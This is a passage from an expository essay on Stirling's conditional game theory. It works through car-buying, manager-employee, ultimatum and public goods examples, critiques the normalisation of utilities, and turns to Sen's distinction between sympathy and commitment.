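Suppose one agent influences a second, and both influence a third. For some combination of conjectures, let *x* be the first agent's utility, *y* the second agent's utility given the first agent's conjecture, and *z* the third agent's utility given both of the others' conjectures. Let *F* be the unknown rule for combining two utilities. We could combine *x* and *y* and then bring in *z*, which gives *F*(*F*(*x*, *y*), *z*). Or we could combine *y* and *z* and then bring in *x*, which gives *F*(*x*, *F*(*y*, *z*)). Invariance to framing requires the results to be equal:

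*F*(*F*(*x*, *y*), *z*) = *F*(*x*, *F*(*y*, *z*)).

The physicist Richard Cox used this equation in 1946 to derive the rules of probability from requirements on reasonable belief. He showed that if *F* is differentiable, there is some function *f* for which

*f*(*F*(*x*, *y*)) = *f*(*x*)*f*(*y*).

Stirling chooses *f*(*x*) = *x*, which gives *F*(*x*, *y*) = *xy*. Addition also satisfies Cox's equation, because (*x* + *y*) + *z* equals *x* + (*y* + *z*), but multiplication has the advantage of keeping the total at 1. The second agent's conditional utilities add up to 1, so multiplying them by *x* divides *x* among the second agent's possible conjectures.

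For *n* agents, the joint utility is

*U*(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ) = *u*₁(*a*₁ | …) × *u*₂(*a*₂ | …) × … × *u*ₙ(*a*ₙ | …),

where *a*₁ is the first agent's conjecture, *a*₂ the second's, and so on, and the dots after each vertical line stand for the conjectures of the agents that influence that one. Stirling calls this result the aggregation theorem. The formula is the same as for a Bayesian network, a diagram that computer scientists use to show which uncertain events depend on which others.

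The joint utilities for the manager and employee are:

| | Employee wants to advertise | Employee wants to test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager wants to launch | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| Manager wants to wait | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Total | 0.59 | 0.41 | 1 |

Invariance to framing requires that we get the same four numbers if we start with the employee, who would have categorical utilities of 0.59 for advertising and 0.41 for testing. The manager would then need conditional utilities. If he most wanted to advertise, her utility for launching would have to be 0.56/0.59, or about 0.95. If he most wanted to test, it would have to be 0.14/0.41, or about 0.34, and she would prefer to wait.

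We can always calculate such numbers, but they may not describe the manager. Stirling and Felin call the condition strong and say it requires some reciprocity. The condition fails if the manager would never take the employee's opinion into account. Her utility for launching would then stay at 0.7 whatever he wanted, and multiplying it by 0.59 gives 0.41 instead of 0.56. The reversed description only has to be possible in principle, but that is still a demanding requirement for a relationship the theory represents with a one-way arrow.

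Stirling and Tummolini offer another argument for multiplication. They call an agent "subjugated" if, whatever outcome it most wants, every joint conjecture in which it wants that outcome gets a lower group score than one in which it wants something else and nobody else's conjecture changes. Multiplication prevents this for an agent with a categorical utility, because adding up the scores of all the joint conjectures in which the agent wants a given outcome gives the agent's own utility for that outcome. Its favourite therefore can't score lower in every case.

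Stirling and Tummolini compare subjugation to a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, and conclude that only the rules of probability prevent subjugation. But their argument doesn't show that multiplication is the only solution. If two agents don't influence each other, adding their utilities would also prevent subjugation, because the sum always rises when an agent wants something it values more.

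### Three people buy a car

Stirling applies the theory to three people, here called Hal, Ines and Jack, who are buying a car together. Hal chooses between a convertible and a sedan, Ines between a domestic and a foreign manufacturer, and Jack between red and green. Hal influences Ines, and both of them influence Jack.

In the general theory, with eight possible cars, Hal has to give eight utilities, one for each car. Ines has to give eight for each car Hal might want, or 64 in all. Jack has to give eight for each of the 64 combinations of what Hal and Ines might want, or 512. The total is 584 utilities, compared with 24 if each person had a categorical utility.

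Stirling reduces this to 20 by assuming that each person ignores some of the details. Hal has no opinion about colour. Ines cares only about the manufacturer, given the model and manufacturer Hal wants. Jack cares only about colour, given the model Hal wants and the manufacturer Ines wants.

Here are Hal's utilities:

| | Domestic | Foreign |
|---|---|---|
| Convertible | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Sedan | 0.3 | 0.2 |

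Ines's utilities depend on which car Hal wants:

| Hal wants | Ines: domestic | Ines: foreign |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic convertible | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Foreign convertible | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Domestic sedan | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Foreign sedan | 0.4 | 0.6 |

And Jack's depend on the model Hal wants and the manufacturer Ines wants:

| Hal's model and Ines's manufacturer | Jack: red | Jack: green |
|---|---|---|
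| Convertible, domestic | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Convertible, foreign | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Sedan, domestic | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sedan, foreign | 0.8 | 0.2 |

To find a joint utility, we multiply one number from each table. Suppose Hal wants a foreign convertible, Ines wants a domestic car, and Jack wants a green one. The joint utility is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.18, the highest of the sixteen combinations. Hal and Ines want different manufacturers, so this score does not describe any single car.

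### What each person prefers after influence

To find out what Ines prefers once Hal has influenced her, we add up the joint utilities of all the combinations in which she wants a domestic car, and do the same for a foreign car. Jack's numbers drop out because his utilities for red and green always add up to 1. Her utility for a domestic car is therefore

0.1 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.49,

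and her utility for a foreign car is 0.51. She started with four rankings and now has one, with a slight preference for a foreign car. The same calculation gives Jack 0.426 for red and 0.574 for green. Hal's utilities do not change, because nobody influences him.

This sum looks like an expected utility, but with Hal's utilities in place of probabilities. His 0.4 for a foreign convertible means that he likes it more than the other cars, not that there is a 40% chance he wants one. The theory therefore gives more weight to what Ines would want if the convertible were his favourite. A critic can reasonably ask why the strength of Hal's preferences should be used as if it were a probability.

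Stirling and Felin describe the resulting utilities as each person's "enlightened self-interest", which takes account of the others' influence. These work like any other utilities, so we can use them to look for Nash equilibria. Stirling and Felin admit that if the theory ended here, it would be "nothing more than a prelude to classical game theory". They think it goes further because the joint utility also yields an ordering for the group.

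### What the group prefers

The joint utility takes a separate conjecture for each agent as input, so it cannot rank cars directly. Since each agent controls only its own action, Stirling keeps the part of each agent's conjecture that concerns its own action and sums the joint utility over the rest. We keep the model from Hal's conjecture, the manufacturer from Ines's and the colour from Jack's.

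Hal's wish about the manufacturer is the only other thing left in the simplified joint utility, so we sum over its two possible values. For a domestic green convertible, this gives

(0.1 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5) × 0.9 = 0.207.

The scores for all eight cars are:

| | Domestic, red | Domestic, green | Foreign, red | Foreign, green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convertible | 0.023 | **0.207** | 0.081 | 0.189 |
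| Sedan | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.192 | 0.048 |

The domestic green convertible comes first even though Hal likes domestic convertibles least, with a utility of 0.1. Most of its score, 0.18 out of 0.207, comes from the combination in which Hal wants a foreign convertible and Ines wants a domestic car. The sum reflects his wish for a convertible and the effect of his wishes on Ines, but not whether the car has the manufacturer he wants. So this group ordering measures how well the agents' wishes about their own parts fit together, which can differ greatly from how much they would like the finished car.

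The group's top car also differs from what the three would choose separately. Adding up the scores in the last table for each person's options gives Hal 0.5 for either model, while Ines prefers foreign by 0.51 to 0.49 and Jack prefers green by 0.574 to 0.426. Stirling calls it a consensus when each person's best option matches the group's top car. Ines would choose a foreign car, so the three need a compromise.

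### How the compromise rule works

Stirling's compromise rule gives each agent a security level, the most it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. Ines can guarantee herself 0.51 by choosing a foreign car, and Jack can guarantee himself 0.574 by choosing green. Hal gets 0.5 from either model. Any compromise must give every agent at least its security level, so only the two foreign green cars remain.

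The group also has a minimum, the lowest individual security level divided by the number of agents. Stirling bases this on John Rawls's theory of justice, which he takes to imply that a society can be no better off than its least advantaged member. Hal has the lowest security level, 0.5, so the minimum for the three agents is 0.5/3, or about 0.167. The domestic green convertible (0.207), the foreign red sedan (0.192) and the foreign green convertible (0.189) all meet it. Of these, only the foreign green convertible also meets each individual's security level, so it is the compromise.

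(Stirling's general definition would give Hal a lower security level, because his utility also depends on the manufacturer, which he doesn't control. His worst case is 0.1 with a convertible and 0.2 with a sedan, so he can guarantee himself only 0.2. The group's minimum then falls to 0.067, but the foreign green sedan still misses it with 0.048, so the compromise is the same.)

The result suits Hal, who likes foreign convertibles best, but it depends heavily on Ines's very slight preference. Ines cares only about the manufacturer, which she controls, so her security level equals her utility for her favourite option. The rule therefore lets her reject every domestic car over a difference of 0.02.

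In other games, there may be no action profile that satisfies both the individuals and the group. Stirling suggests lowering the group's minimum a little at a time until one does, or having individuals lower their security levels. If no profile qualifies even at the group's lowest possible minimum, he considers the system dysfunctional. If several profiles qualify, the group can choose the one with the highest group score.

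### The ultimatum minigame

Stirling and Felin use the ultimatum game to show how conditional preferences could explain why people reject money. In their simplified version, the proposer can make only two offers. The generous offer gives the responder a share *h* of the money, which is at most half, and the low offer gives him a smaller share *l*.

In their version, two emotions, each rated from 0 to 1, replace the monetary payoffs. Indignation, δ, measures how easily a low offer offends the responder, and intemperance, τ, describes the proposer. The paper describes a proposer with τ near 1 as extremely greedy, but in its formulas τ is her utility for the generous offer. The results below follow the formulas, so a higher τ means a more generous proposer.

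The proposer's utility is τ for the generous offer and 1 − τ for the low one. If the responder supposes she most wants to make the generous offer, his utility is 1 for accepting and 0 for rejecting. If he supposes she most wants to make the low offer, his utility is 1 − δ for accepting and δ for rejecting. Each player has preferences only about their own action, which keeps the game small. In the general version, the proposer would need four utilities and the responder sixteen.

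Multiplying gives a group score for each outcome:

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Generous offer | τ | 0 |
| Low offer | (1 − τ)(1 − δ) | (1 − τ)δ |

The group never ranks a rejected generous offer first. It favours an accepted generous offer when τ is above both (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) and δ/(1 + δ). If τ is below either threshold, it favours a low offer, which the responder accepts if δ is less than 1/2 and rejects if it is greater than 1/2.

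We can also find what each player prefers. The proposer prefers the generous offer when τ is above 1/2. The responder's utility for accepting is

τ × 1 + (1 − τ)(1 − δ) = 1 − δ + δτ,

so he prefers to accept when δ(1 − τ) is below 1/2. Here are the results for five pairs of players:

| τ | δ | Group's top outcome | Proposer prefers | Responder prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | Generous, accepted (0.60) | Generous | Accept |
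| 0.2 | 0.2 | Low, accepted (0.64) | Low | Accept |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | Low, rejected (0.64) | Low | Reject |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | Generous, accepted (0.40) | Low | Accept |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | Low, rejected (0.48) | Low | Accept |

In the first three rows, the players' separate preferences lead to the group's top outcome. This always happens when τ is above 1/2, however indignant the responder is, because a generous proposer gives him nothing to be indignant about. In the third row, that outcome leaves both players with no money, even though a greedy proposer and an easily offended responder fit together in Stirling and Felin's sense.

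In the last two rows, the individual and group preferences conflict. With τ and δ both at 0.4, the group favours the generous offer but the proposer prefers the low one. With τ at 0.4 and δ at 0.8, the group's top outcome is a rejected low offer, but the responder prefers overall to accept, by 0.52 to 0.48.

That overall preference is misleading because it averages the responder's attitudes to both offers. If he supposes that the proposer wants to make the low offer, he prefers rejecting it by 0.8 to 0.2. He prefers accepting on average only because he would gladly accept a generous offer, and the proposer's utility for that offer is 0.4. In a real ultimatum game he sees the offer before he answers, so he doesn't need to average. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that conditional games can't be drawn as a game tree, which shows moves in order, and suggests treating the preferences as combined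 before play begins.

Stirling and Felin present the minigame as an illustration and don't estimate τ or δ from experiments. The group scores don't include the offer sizes, *h* and *l*, so describing a responder who rejects 10% of the money but accepts 40% requires a different δ for each offer. δ must also change if, as experiments suggest, an 8/2 split offends him less when the proposer's only alternative was to keep everything. A theorist can choose values that fit each case, but the minigame has no rule for predicting how indignation changes from one offer to another.

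## Does conditional game theory represent something that ordinary games cannot?

Stirling and Felin describe the preferences that players have after being influenced as "indistinguishable in structure" from the fixed preferences of the standard theory. A theorist who learns what Hal, Ines and Jack want by the time they reach the showroom can represent those preferences in an ordinary payoff table.

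Whatever conditional game theory adds must therefore lie in its account of how the preferences formed or in its ordering for the group.

### Where Ines's preference came from

Ines's final utilities, 0.49 for a domestic car and 0.51 for a foreign one, don't tell us what she would want if someone else took Hal's place. Her conditional utilities do. Let the new buyer have a utility of 0.6 for the domestic sedan, 0.2 for the foreign convertible and 0.1 for each of the other two cars. Her utility for a domestic car becomes

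0.1 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.53,

so she now prefers domestic. A payoff table that recorded only her final preferences would have to be rewritten from scratch.

The function *V* served a similar purpose when Ann cared about Bo's enjoyment, but Ines, unlike Ann, doesn't have to say which preferences she would like the other person to have.

Stirling and Tummolini also mention a basic model of influence, from a literature that goes back to the 1950s, in which a person's adjusted utility is a weighted average of her own original utility and the utilities of the people who influence her. For example, Ann's original utilities might be 0.3 for the opera and 0.7 for the film, and Bo's 0.9 and 0.1. If Ann weights her own utilities and Bo's equally, her adjusted utility for the opera is 0.6.

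With one influencer, this is a special case of Stirling's formula. Let Ann's conditional utility for the opera be 0.65 if Bo most wants the opera (half of her own 0.3 plus half of 1) and 0.15 if he most wants the film (half of 0.3 plus half of 0). Her utility for the opera is then 0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.6, as before. Conditional utilities also cover people who don't simply move towards whoever influences them. For example, Ines prefers a foreign car if Hal most wants a domestic convertible, and a domestic car if he most wants a domestic sedan. This is a gain in flexibility, although it concerns what happens before the game.

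### What the group ordering adds

The group ordering contains information that the individual preferences lack. In a version of the manager and employee example with new numbers, she has a utility of 0.6 for launching and 0.4 for waiting. If he supposes that she most wants to launch, he is indifferent between advertising and testing. If he supposes that she most wants to wait, he has a utility of 1 for testing and 0 for advertising. His overall utilities are therefore 0.3 for advertising and 0.7 for testing.

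Compare them with a second pair who have the same overall utilities but don't influence each other. Here are the group scores:

| | With influence | Without influence |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, advertise | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Launch, test | 0.30 | **0.42** |
| Wait, advertise | 0 | 0.12 |
| Wait, test | **0.40** | 0.28 |

In both pairs, the manager prefers to launch and the employee prefers to test. The group ordering ranks waiting and testing highest for the first pair, but launching and testing highest for the second. No formula that used only the individuals' final utilities could produce both orderings.

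It is less clear why anyone should act on the difference. The manager in the first pair would rather launch, and this preference already reflects everyone who influences her. Stirling and Felin say that members can use the group's ordering to learn the effect of their joint actions and as a basis for negotiation. They don't treat the group as an extra player that could overrule the manager.

The group ordering has little effect here under the compromise rule. Each of the two cares only about their own action, so each can guarantee their favourite, and the rule excludes everything else. The only option left is launching and testing, whose score of 0.30 exactly meets the group's minimum. In any game of this kind, unless someone is indifferent or lowers a threshold, the group ordering can only be used to accept or reject what the individuals would have chosen anyway.

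An engineer can give the ordering more authority by programming machines to follow it, and then it matters a great deal whether the scores are meaningful.

### Moving the zero

Stirling multiplies utilities as if they were probabilities, so he needs them to be non-negative and add up to 1. Stirling and Felin say that we may assume this "without loss of generality", using a positive affine transformation if necessary. Stirling gave the same justification in 2011, and Ross and colleagues repeat it in 2024. The transformation preserves each agent's own preferences. But Stirling then multiplies one agent's utilities by another's, and the product can depend on which transformation we picked.

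Hal's utilities in the car example already add up to 1, but other numbers represent the same preferences and also add up to 1. Subtract 0.1 from each of them and divide the results by their total, 0.6. (This check is not Stirling's own.)

| Hal's utility | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic convertible | 0.1 | 0 |
| Foreign convertible | 0.4 | 1/2 |
| Domestic sedan | 0.3 | 1/3 |
| Foreign sedan | 0.2 | 1/6 |

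Hal would make exactly the same choices among cars, and among gambles over cars, with either column. Ines's utility for a domestic car, however, becomes

0 × 0.3 + 1/2 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 0.6 + 1/6 × 0.4 = 0.517.

She used to prefer a foreign car by 0.51 to 0.49, and now she prefers a domestic one by 0.517 to 0.483. Only her von Neumann–Morgenstern preferences have changed, and they changed only because we wrote Hal's down differently.

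Multiplying all of Hal's utilities by the same positive number doesn't change Ines's preference, because it scales both of her totals equally. Adding a constant *c* to each of his utilities can change it, because each car's total then rises by *c* times the sum of her four conditional utilities for that car. That sum is 1.8 for a domestic car and 2.2 for a foreign one, so raising *c* favours foreign and lowering it favours domestic. Subtracting anything more than 0.05 reverses her preference.

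The rescaling also changes the group's decision. With the original numbers, the three compromised on a foreign green convertible, which Hal likes best. With the rescaled numbers, they buy the domestic green convertible, which Hal likes least but which has the highest group score, 0.225. Ines now prefers domestic, Jack still prefers green, and Hal's totals for the two models are still equal, so none of these counts against that car.

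The problem can arise without a preference as slight as Ines's, and it is worse when an agent has only two options, because any two numbers in the same order then represent the same von Neumann–Morgenstern preference. The manager in the original example had utilities of 0.7 for launching and 0.3 for waiting, which gave the employee a utility of 0.59 for advertising. We could equally have written her preference as 0.51 and 0.49. His utility for advertising would then be 0.51 × 0.8 + 0.49 × 0.1 = 0.457, and he would prefer to test. The greed and indignation numbers in the ultimatum minigame are just as arbitrary if they are meant to be von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities.

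### Could the numbers be weights?

The best reply is that Hal's numbers are weights as well as utilities. His 0.1 for a domestic convertible would mean that this wish counts a tenth as much as all his wishes together, and 0 would mean that it doesn't count at all. Subtracting 0.1 would then change the facts about Hal, so it would be unsurprising if Ines changed her mind.

This reply makes the calculation coherent, but accepting it means giving up the claim that the normalisation is harmless. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's gambles can reveal that the step from a domestic convertible to a foreign sedan is as large for Hal as the step from a foreign sedan to a domestic sedan, but not where his zero is. A theorist who wants to apply the theory to people needs another way to measure the weights.

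Probabilities do have a meaningful zero. If 0.4 were the chance that Hal most wants a foreign convertible, averaging Ines's conditional utilities would give her ordinary expected utility over Hal's types, provided that her four rankings were on a common scale. This would be Harsanyi's model of uncertainty about preferences, whereas Stirling wants Hal's utilities to describe how much he likes each car.

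We could also require everyone's worst outcome to have a utility of 0. Each person's preferences would then allow only one set of utilities, unless the person is indifferent among all the options. But anyone with two options would have utilities of 1 and 0, so the rule can't represent the partial influence in Stirling's examples. The rule also makes the result depend on options that nobody wants. Suppose Hal can also choose a third model, a van, and that on his original scale it is 0.1 below the domestic convertible, whoever makes the van. The van now gets 0 and the four cars get their original utilities back, so adding a van that Ines and Hal will never buy makes Ines prefer a foreign car again.

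The reply works better for machines. A designer can decide what the weights in a robot's program mean and choose them to produce good behaviour. The robot has no von Neumann–Morgenstern preferences for her to respect until she writes them. Here, conditional game theory is a way to specify behaviour, and she can judge it by the behaviour it produces.

### Bets that lose whatever happens

Stirling and Tummolini also argue that multiplication prevents subjugation, in which a group gives lower scores whenever an agent wants its favourite outcome. They claim that subjugation is mathematically equivalent to a set of bets that is certain to lose money.

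In their version, a gambler makes two bets, each of which costs more than 50 cents and pays $1 if it wins. One wins if the agent prefers a certain outcome to all others, and the other wins if the group gives lower scores when the agent wants that outcome. They conclude that the gambler pays more than $1 in total and gets back $1 whatever happens.

This would be a sure loss if exactly one of the bets always paid. But by their definition, the second statement is true of a subjugated agent whenever the first is. The gambler would then win both bets and collect $2, which could easily be more than he paid.

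On a more charitable reading, the agent's utility for an outcome is the price of a bet that the agent wants it, and the group's scores set the price of a bet that the agent doesn't. If the utility and the scores disagree, someone who trusts both can pay more than $1 for a pair of bets that returns exactly $1. Multiplication prevents this for an agent with a categorical utility. But a group's low score for one member's favourite doesn't by itself lose anyone money, so the argument has to assume that utilities are betting prices, which is much of what Stirling and Tummolini needed to establish.

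The need to avoid subjugation doesn't determine where to put the zero either. Hal isn't subjugated with either set of numbers, since his favourite car keeps the highest total in each. But this gives him little protection, because with the rescaled numbers the group still chooses his least favourite car.

### Favourites and whole rankings

Ines's preferences depend on which car Hal most wants, but she might also care how he ranks the others. If opera is Bo's favourite, a considerate Ann could suggest the film when he would enjoy it almost as much, and the opera when he can't stand films. In conditional game theory, she has the same ranking in both cases, because her ranking depends only on his favourite.

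When Stirling and Felin introduce the manager, they describe the employee's four rankings as conditioned on four possible preference orderings of the manager's, but they have conditioned only on her top choice. Four outcomes can be ordered in 24 ways without ties, so conditioning on her full ordering would require specifying a ranking for each of the 24. With eight cars, there would be 40,320 orderings.

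Those numbers are a good practical reason to condition on favourites alone. Stirling could also reply that the rest of Hal's ranking does matter, because his utilities for the other cars determine how much weight Ines's other conditional rankings get. This is true, but the result is puzzling. Hal most wants a foreign convertible, and Ines is indifferent between manufacturers if that is his favourite. Yet she prefers a foreign car, entirely because of the rankings she would have if his favourite were something else.

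Framing invariance, the condition that justifies multiplication, is also demanding, since it fails for a manager who would never consider her employee's opinion. Stirling and Felin reply that ordinary games satisfy it automatically, so their theory assumes less than the standard one. This is true of the preferences that each theory allows, but ordinary game theory doesn't need the condition because it never combines those preferences into a joint utility.

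### When influence runs both ways

Stirling's original theory excluded loops, so it could not represent most friendships. Ross and colleagues credit the extension to loops to a 2021 chapter by Ross and Stirling, and they cite Stirling's 2016 book, *Theory of Social Choice on Networks*, for a proof of the theorem it relies on. In the extension, the agents update their utilities in turn until the utilities stop changing.

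Let the manager and employee influence each other. Write *m* for her utility for launching and *e* for his utility for advertising. He keeps his original conditional utilities, 0.8 for advertising if she most wants to launch and 0.1 if she most wants to wait. Her utility for launching is 0.9 if he most wants to advertise and 0.2 if he most wants to test. Each round of updating uses

*e* = 0.8*m* + 0.1(1 − *m*) = 0.1 + 0.7*m*

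*m* = 0.9*e* + 0.2(1 − *e*) = 0.2 + 0.7*e*.

If she starts at 0.7, he moves to 0.59, she moves to 0.613, he moves to 0.529, and so on. They settle at *m* = 0.53 and *e* = 0.47, so she slightly prefers to launch and he slightly prefers to test.

Such a process is a Markov chain. The convergence theorem guarantees a single steady state if every entry in the table of influences is above zero after one or more full round trips. Ross and colleagues allow the rounds to represent either real time or just steps in a calculation.

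The theorem doesn't cover every case. If Ann and Bo each want exactly what the other wants, they keep whatever preference they start with, so there is no single steady state. If Ann copies Bo but he always wants the opposite of what she wants, their preferences can switch back and forth forever. If they hesitate even slightly in responding, the switching dies down and both end up indifferent.

When the theorem applies, the starting point has no effect on the result. The manager ends at 0.53 whether she began by strongly wanting to launch or strongly wanting to wait. Her own tastes therefore affect the result only if they are built into her responses to the employee. In a system of interdependent utilities, by contrast, Ann's private enjoyment remains part of her utility however many times she and Bo react to each other.

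The extension doesn't solve the problem of the arbitrary zero. Changing the employee's utilities from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.4 leaves the employee's preference between the two options the same, but the manager's utility for launching then settles at 0.42, so she prefers to wait.

### Norms in a public goods game

Conditional games have no tree form, because solving a game tree requires each player's payoffs to stay the same throughout. Stirling and Tummolini call conditional preferences "dynamic", but in the version without loops, a theorist calculates everyone's final preferences once, before anyone moves.

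Ross and colleagues respond to this limit by using the two kinds of game for different tasks. Conditional games would model the slow process in which a community shapes its members' preferences. A theorist would then hold those preferences fixed and use an ordinary game tree to check whether the resulting behaviour is an equilibrium. They compare this to John Nash's proposal to test a bargaining solution by finding a game of individual moves in which it is an equilibrium.

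Their example adapts Erik Kimbrough and Alexander Vostroknutov's 2016 model of norms. Four players have $50 each and can contribute $50, $25 or nothing to a common project. Each player then receives half of the total. If everyone contributes $50, each ends up with $100, but a player gets back only 50 cents of each dollar she contributes.

The norm is to contribute $25. A player who breaks it by contributing nothing saves $12.50 but loses utility equal to 18.877 times her sensitivity to the norm, so she follows it if her sensitivity is above about 0.662. She feels this loss only if the average contribution in the previous round was exactly $25, so one player with low sensitivity is enough to end cooperation.

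Ross and colleagues simulated 100 trials of 50 rounds in two populations. In population A, players had fixed sensitivities drawn at random from a range centred on the threshold, and their first contributions were also random. First-round contributions average $25 in 19 of 81 equally likely cases, and all four players' sensitivities are above the threshold one time in sixteen. Lasting cooperation should therefore take hold in about one trial in 68.

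Population B played the same game with episodes of mindshaping at the start and at random points. In an episode, each player supposes what the other three most want to contribute. If those contributions average $25, her sensitivity changes by a different multiplier for each amount she might contribute herself. The players' conditional utilities then influence one another until they reach a steady state. Here are four of the seven settings, with the number of times players complied with the norm:

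| Multipliers for contributing $50, $25 and $0 | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 3.0, 1.0 | 105 | 147 |
| 0.5, 2.5, 0.5 | 194 | 392 |
| 0.2, 2.5, 0.2 | 185 | 2,598 |
| 0.5, 3.0, 0.5 | 126 | 4,653 |

The multipliers don't apply to population A, so the variation in its column is chance. The differences in the last two rows are far too large to be chance. As expected, compliance rises when the model makes people more sensitive to a norm they suppose others accept. The results are more informative about how strong the effect must be, since mindshaping makes almost no difference as the multiplier for contributing $25 falls towards 2.2, whatever the other two multipliers are.

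The arbitrary zero matters here too, because Ross and colleagues turn dollar payoffs into conditional utilities by dividing each payoff by the total. If a player supposes that the others want to contribute nothing, her payoffs from contributing $50, $25 and $0 are $25, $37.50 and $50, which become utilities of 0.22, 0.33 and 0.44. Paying everyone an extra $100 for turning up changes these utilities to 0.30, 0.33 and 0.36. The payment weakens the preferences that spread through the group, even though it doesn't change what any player would gain by contributing less.

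Ross and colleagues offer the simulation as a "formal proof-of-concept" rather than an empirical theory of norms. They most want to represent a process the economist Timur Kuran described, in which people publicly follow a norm they privately dislike and eventually come to like it. An ordinary game with fixed payoffs can explain why people hide their dislike, since each may fear the consequences of speaking out, but it can't explain how they come to like the norm. Some economic models also let preferences change, so conditional games aren't the only way to represent this process.

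### How much outside testing has the theory had?

Independent assessments of conditional game theory are scarce. Hofmeyr and Ross argue that it generalises existing accounts of how people choose as members of a team, but Ross has developed the theory with Stirling and wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's favourable account of it. Experiments on intentions and norms show that people respond to one another in ways that money alone doesn't explain, but these experiments didn't test Stirling's multiplication rule.

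To test the theory directly, an experimenter would elicit Ines's ranking under each supposition about Hal, measure Hal's utilities, and then observe what she wants once she knows his preferences. The experimenter would need a rule for placing the zero of Hal's utility scale before seeing her answer, because otherwise the theory could fit either result in the car example. Wherever the zero is, the theory predicts that if Ines prefers a foreign car under every supposition about Hal, she will still prefer it after he has influenced her. But any model that averages her conditional utilities makes the same prediction, so confirming it would give little support to Stirling's choice of weights.

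## Can people act on aims that are not their own preferences?

Once Hal has influenced Ines, she still acts on her own preferences, though they are new ones. Other people also affect what Edgeworth's sympathetic bargainers and Levine's types want, and each of them then pursues what she wants. Amartya Sen denies that people always act on their own preferences. Theorists of team reasoning raise a different problem: two people can want exactly the same thing and still have no reason to do what would bring it about.

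### Sympathy and commitment

Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, separates sympathy from commitment. A person has sympathy if someone else's situation affects her own welfare, as when news of torture makes her feel sick. She acts on a commitment if she chooses something she believes will leave her worse off than another available option. For example, she might try to stop torture because she thinks it is wrong, even though hearing about it makes her feel no worse. Sen regards acting from sympathy as egoistic in one sense, because a sympathetic person gains when the other person does. The linked utilities of Romeo and Juliet describe sympathy in Sen's sense.

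In one of his examples, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first complains that this is unfair. The second asks which apple he would have taken, and the first says the small one. The second replies that the first has nothing to complain about, since he got the small one.

If the first boy would have left the large apple for the other boy out of sympathy, the other boy's enjoyment of it should please him just as much now. His anger suggests that he would have acted out of commitment, taking the smaller apple because he thought it was the decent thing to do.

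For Sen, an act can also be commitment even if it serves the person's welfare. A woman may benefit from keeping a promise, but if she would have kept it even at a loss, the benefit doesn't explain why she kept it.

### Ranking one's own rankings

Economists usually give each person one preference ordering, which has to represent her interests and welfare, her idea of what she ought to do, and her actual choices. In a passage quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), Sen asks, "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" He thinks that someone who had no use for these distinctions would be consistent but "a bit of a fool".

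Harsanyi had given each person two preference orderings, one ethical and one subjective. According to *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), Sen considered this an advance but objected that it gives no basis for choosing when the two conflict. He proposed that a person can also rank her possible preference rankings, for example from most to least moral. A suspect in the prisoner's dilemma might have a selfish ranking that puts informing on a quiet partner first, but think it would be better to have one that puts mutual silence first. She might then act on the ranking she thinks is better, even though the selfish one still describes what is good for her.

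If both suspects act on the better ranking, they can both stay quiet without either expecting to lose by it. But if that ranking still puts informing above staying quiet when the other suspect informs, mutual informing is also an equilibrium, and each suspect needs some further reason to expect the other to stay quiet.

In *Theories of Team Agency* (2007), the philosopher Natalie Gold and the economist Robert Sugden object more generally that Sen's committed person still acts as an individual, following a ranking of outcomes. She has replaced one set of payoffs with another, and the usual analysis applies to the new set.

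### Whose goal is it?

Sen went further in 1985, when he argued that people can violate "self-goal choice", his name for the assumption that each of a person's choices serves her own goals. *The Idea of Justice* (2009) gives the example of a passenger in a window seat on a sunny day. The man beside her asks her to lower the shade so that he can see his computer game. She thinks the game is silly and that he would do better to read the news, but she lowers the shade. In Sen's view, she is letting him pursue his goal without adopting it as her own.

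*Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (Peter and Schmid, 2005) introduces papers on Sen's argument, including replies by Philip Pettit and Daniel Hausman. Pettit accepts that commitments can change a person's goals, but he finds it mysterious that they could make her act on goals that aren't hers. A person who acts intentionally acts for the sake of some goal, so if the passenger lowered the shade on purpose, she must have had a goal that lowering it served, such as being polite.

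Hausman replies that "preference" should refer to a person's total ranking, which takes account of everything she considers relevant, including duties and promises. On this usage, if the passenger lowered the shade after considering all of this, she preferred to lower it. Sympathy and commitment are then different reasons for having a preference, and a person who acts from commitment never acts against her preferences.

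Hausman's usage is clearer than Sen's, and it keeps the most useful point in Sen's distinction, that the reason for a preference affects what a person will do in other situations. If the passenger wanted her neighbour to enjoy his game, she would offer to lower the shade before he asked, and she would be sorry if his battery died. If she was only letting him have his way, she might do neither. A total ranking can describe the passenger in either case, as long as it distinguishes lowering the shade on request from lowering it unasked.

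Pettit's argument is harder to assess because it depends on what makes a goal someone's own. The passenger could have the goal of being polite, but we may be attributing it to her only because she lowered the shade. Hans Bernhard Schmid, one of the symposium's editors, thinks the discussion neglects shared goals. When two people carry a piano upstairs, getting it there can be a goal they hold together, rather than one person's goal or a pair of matching private goals.

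### Complete agreement with two equilibria

The game Hi-Lo shows why shared goals might matter to game theory. Ann and Bo each choose High or Low without communicating. They get 10 each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low, and nothing if they choose differently.

| | Bo: High | Bo: Low |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: High | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| Ann: Low | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

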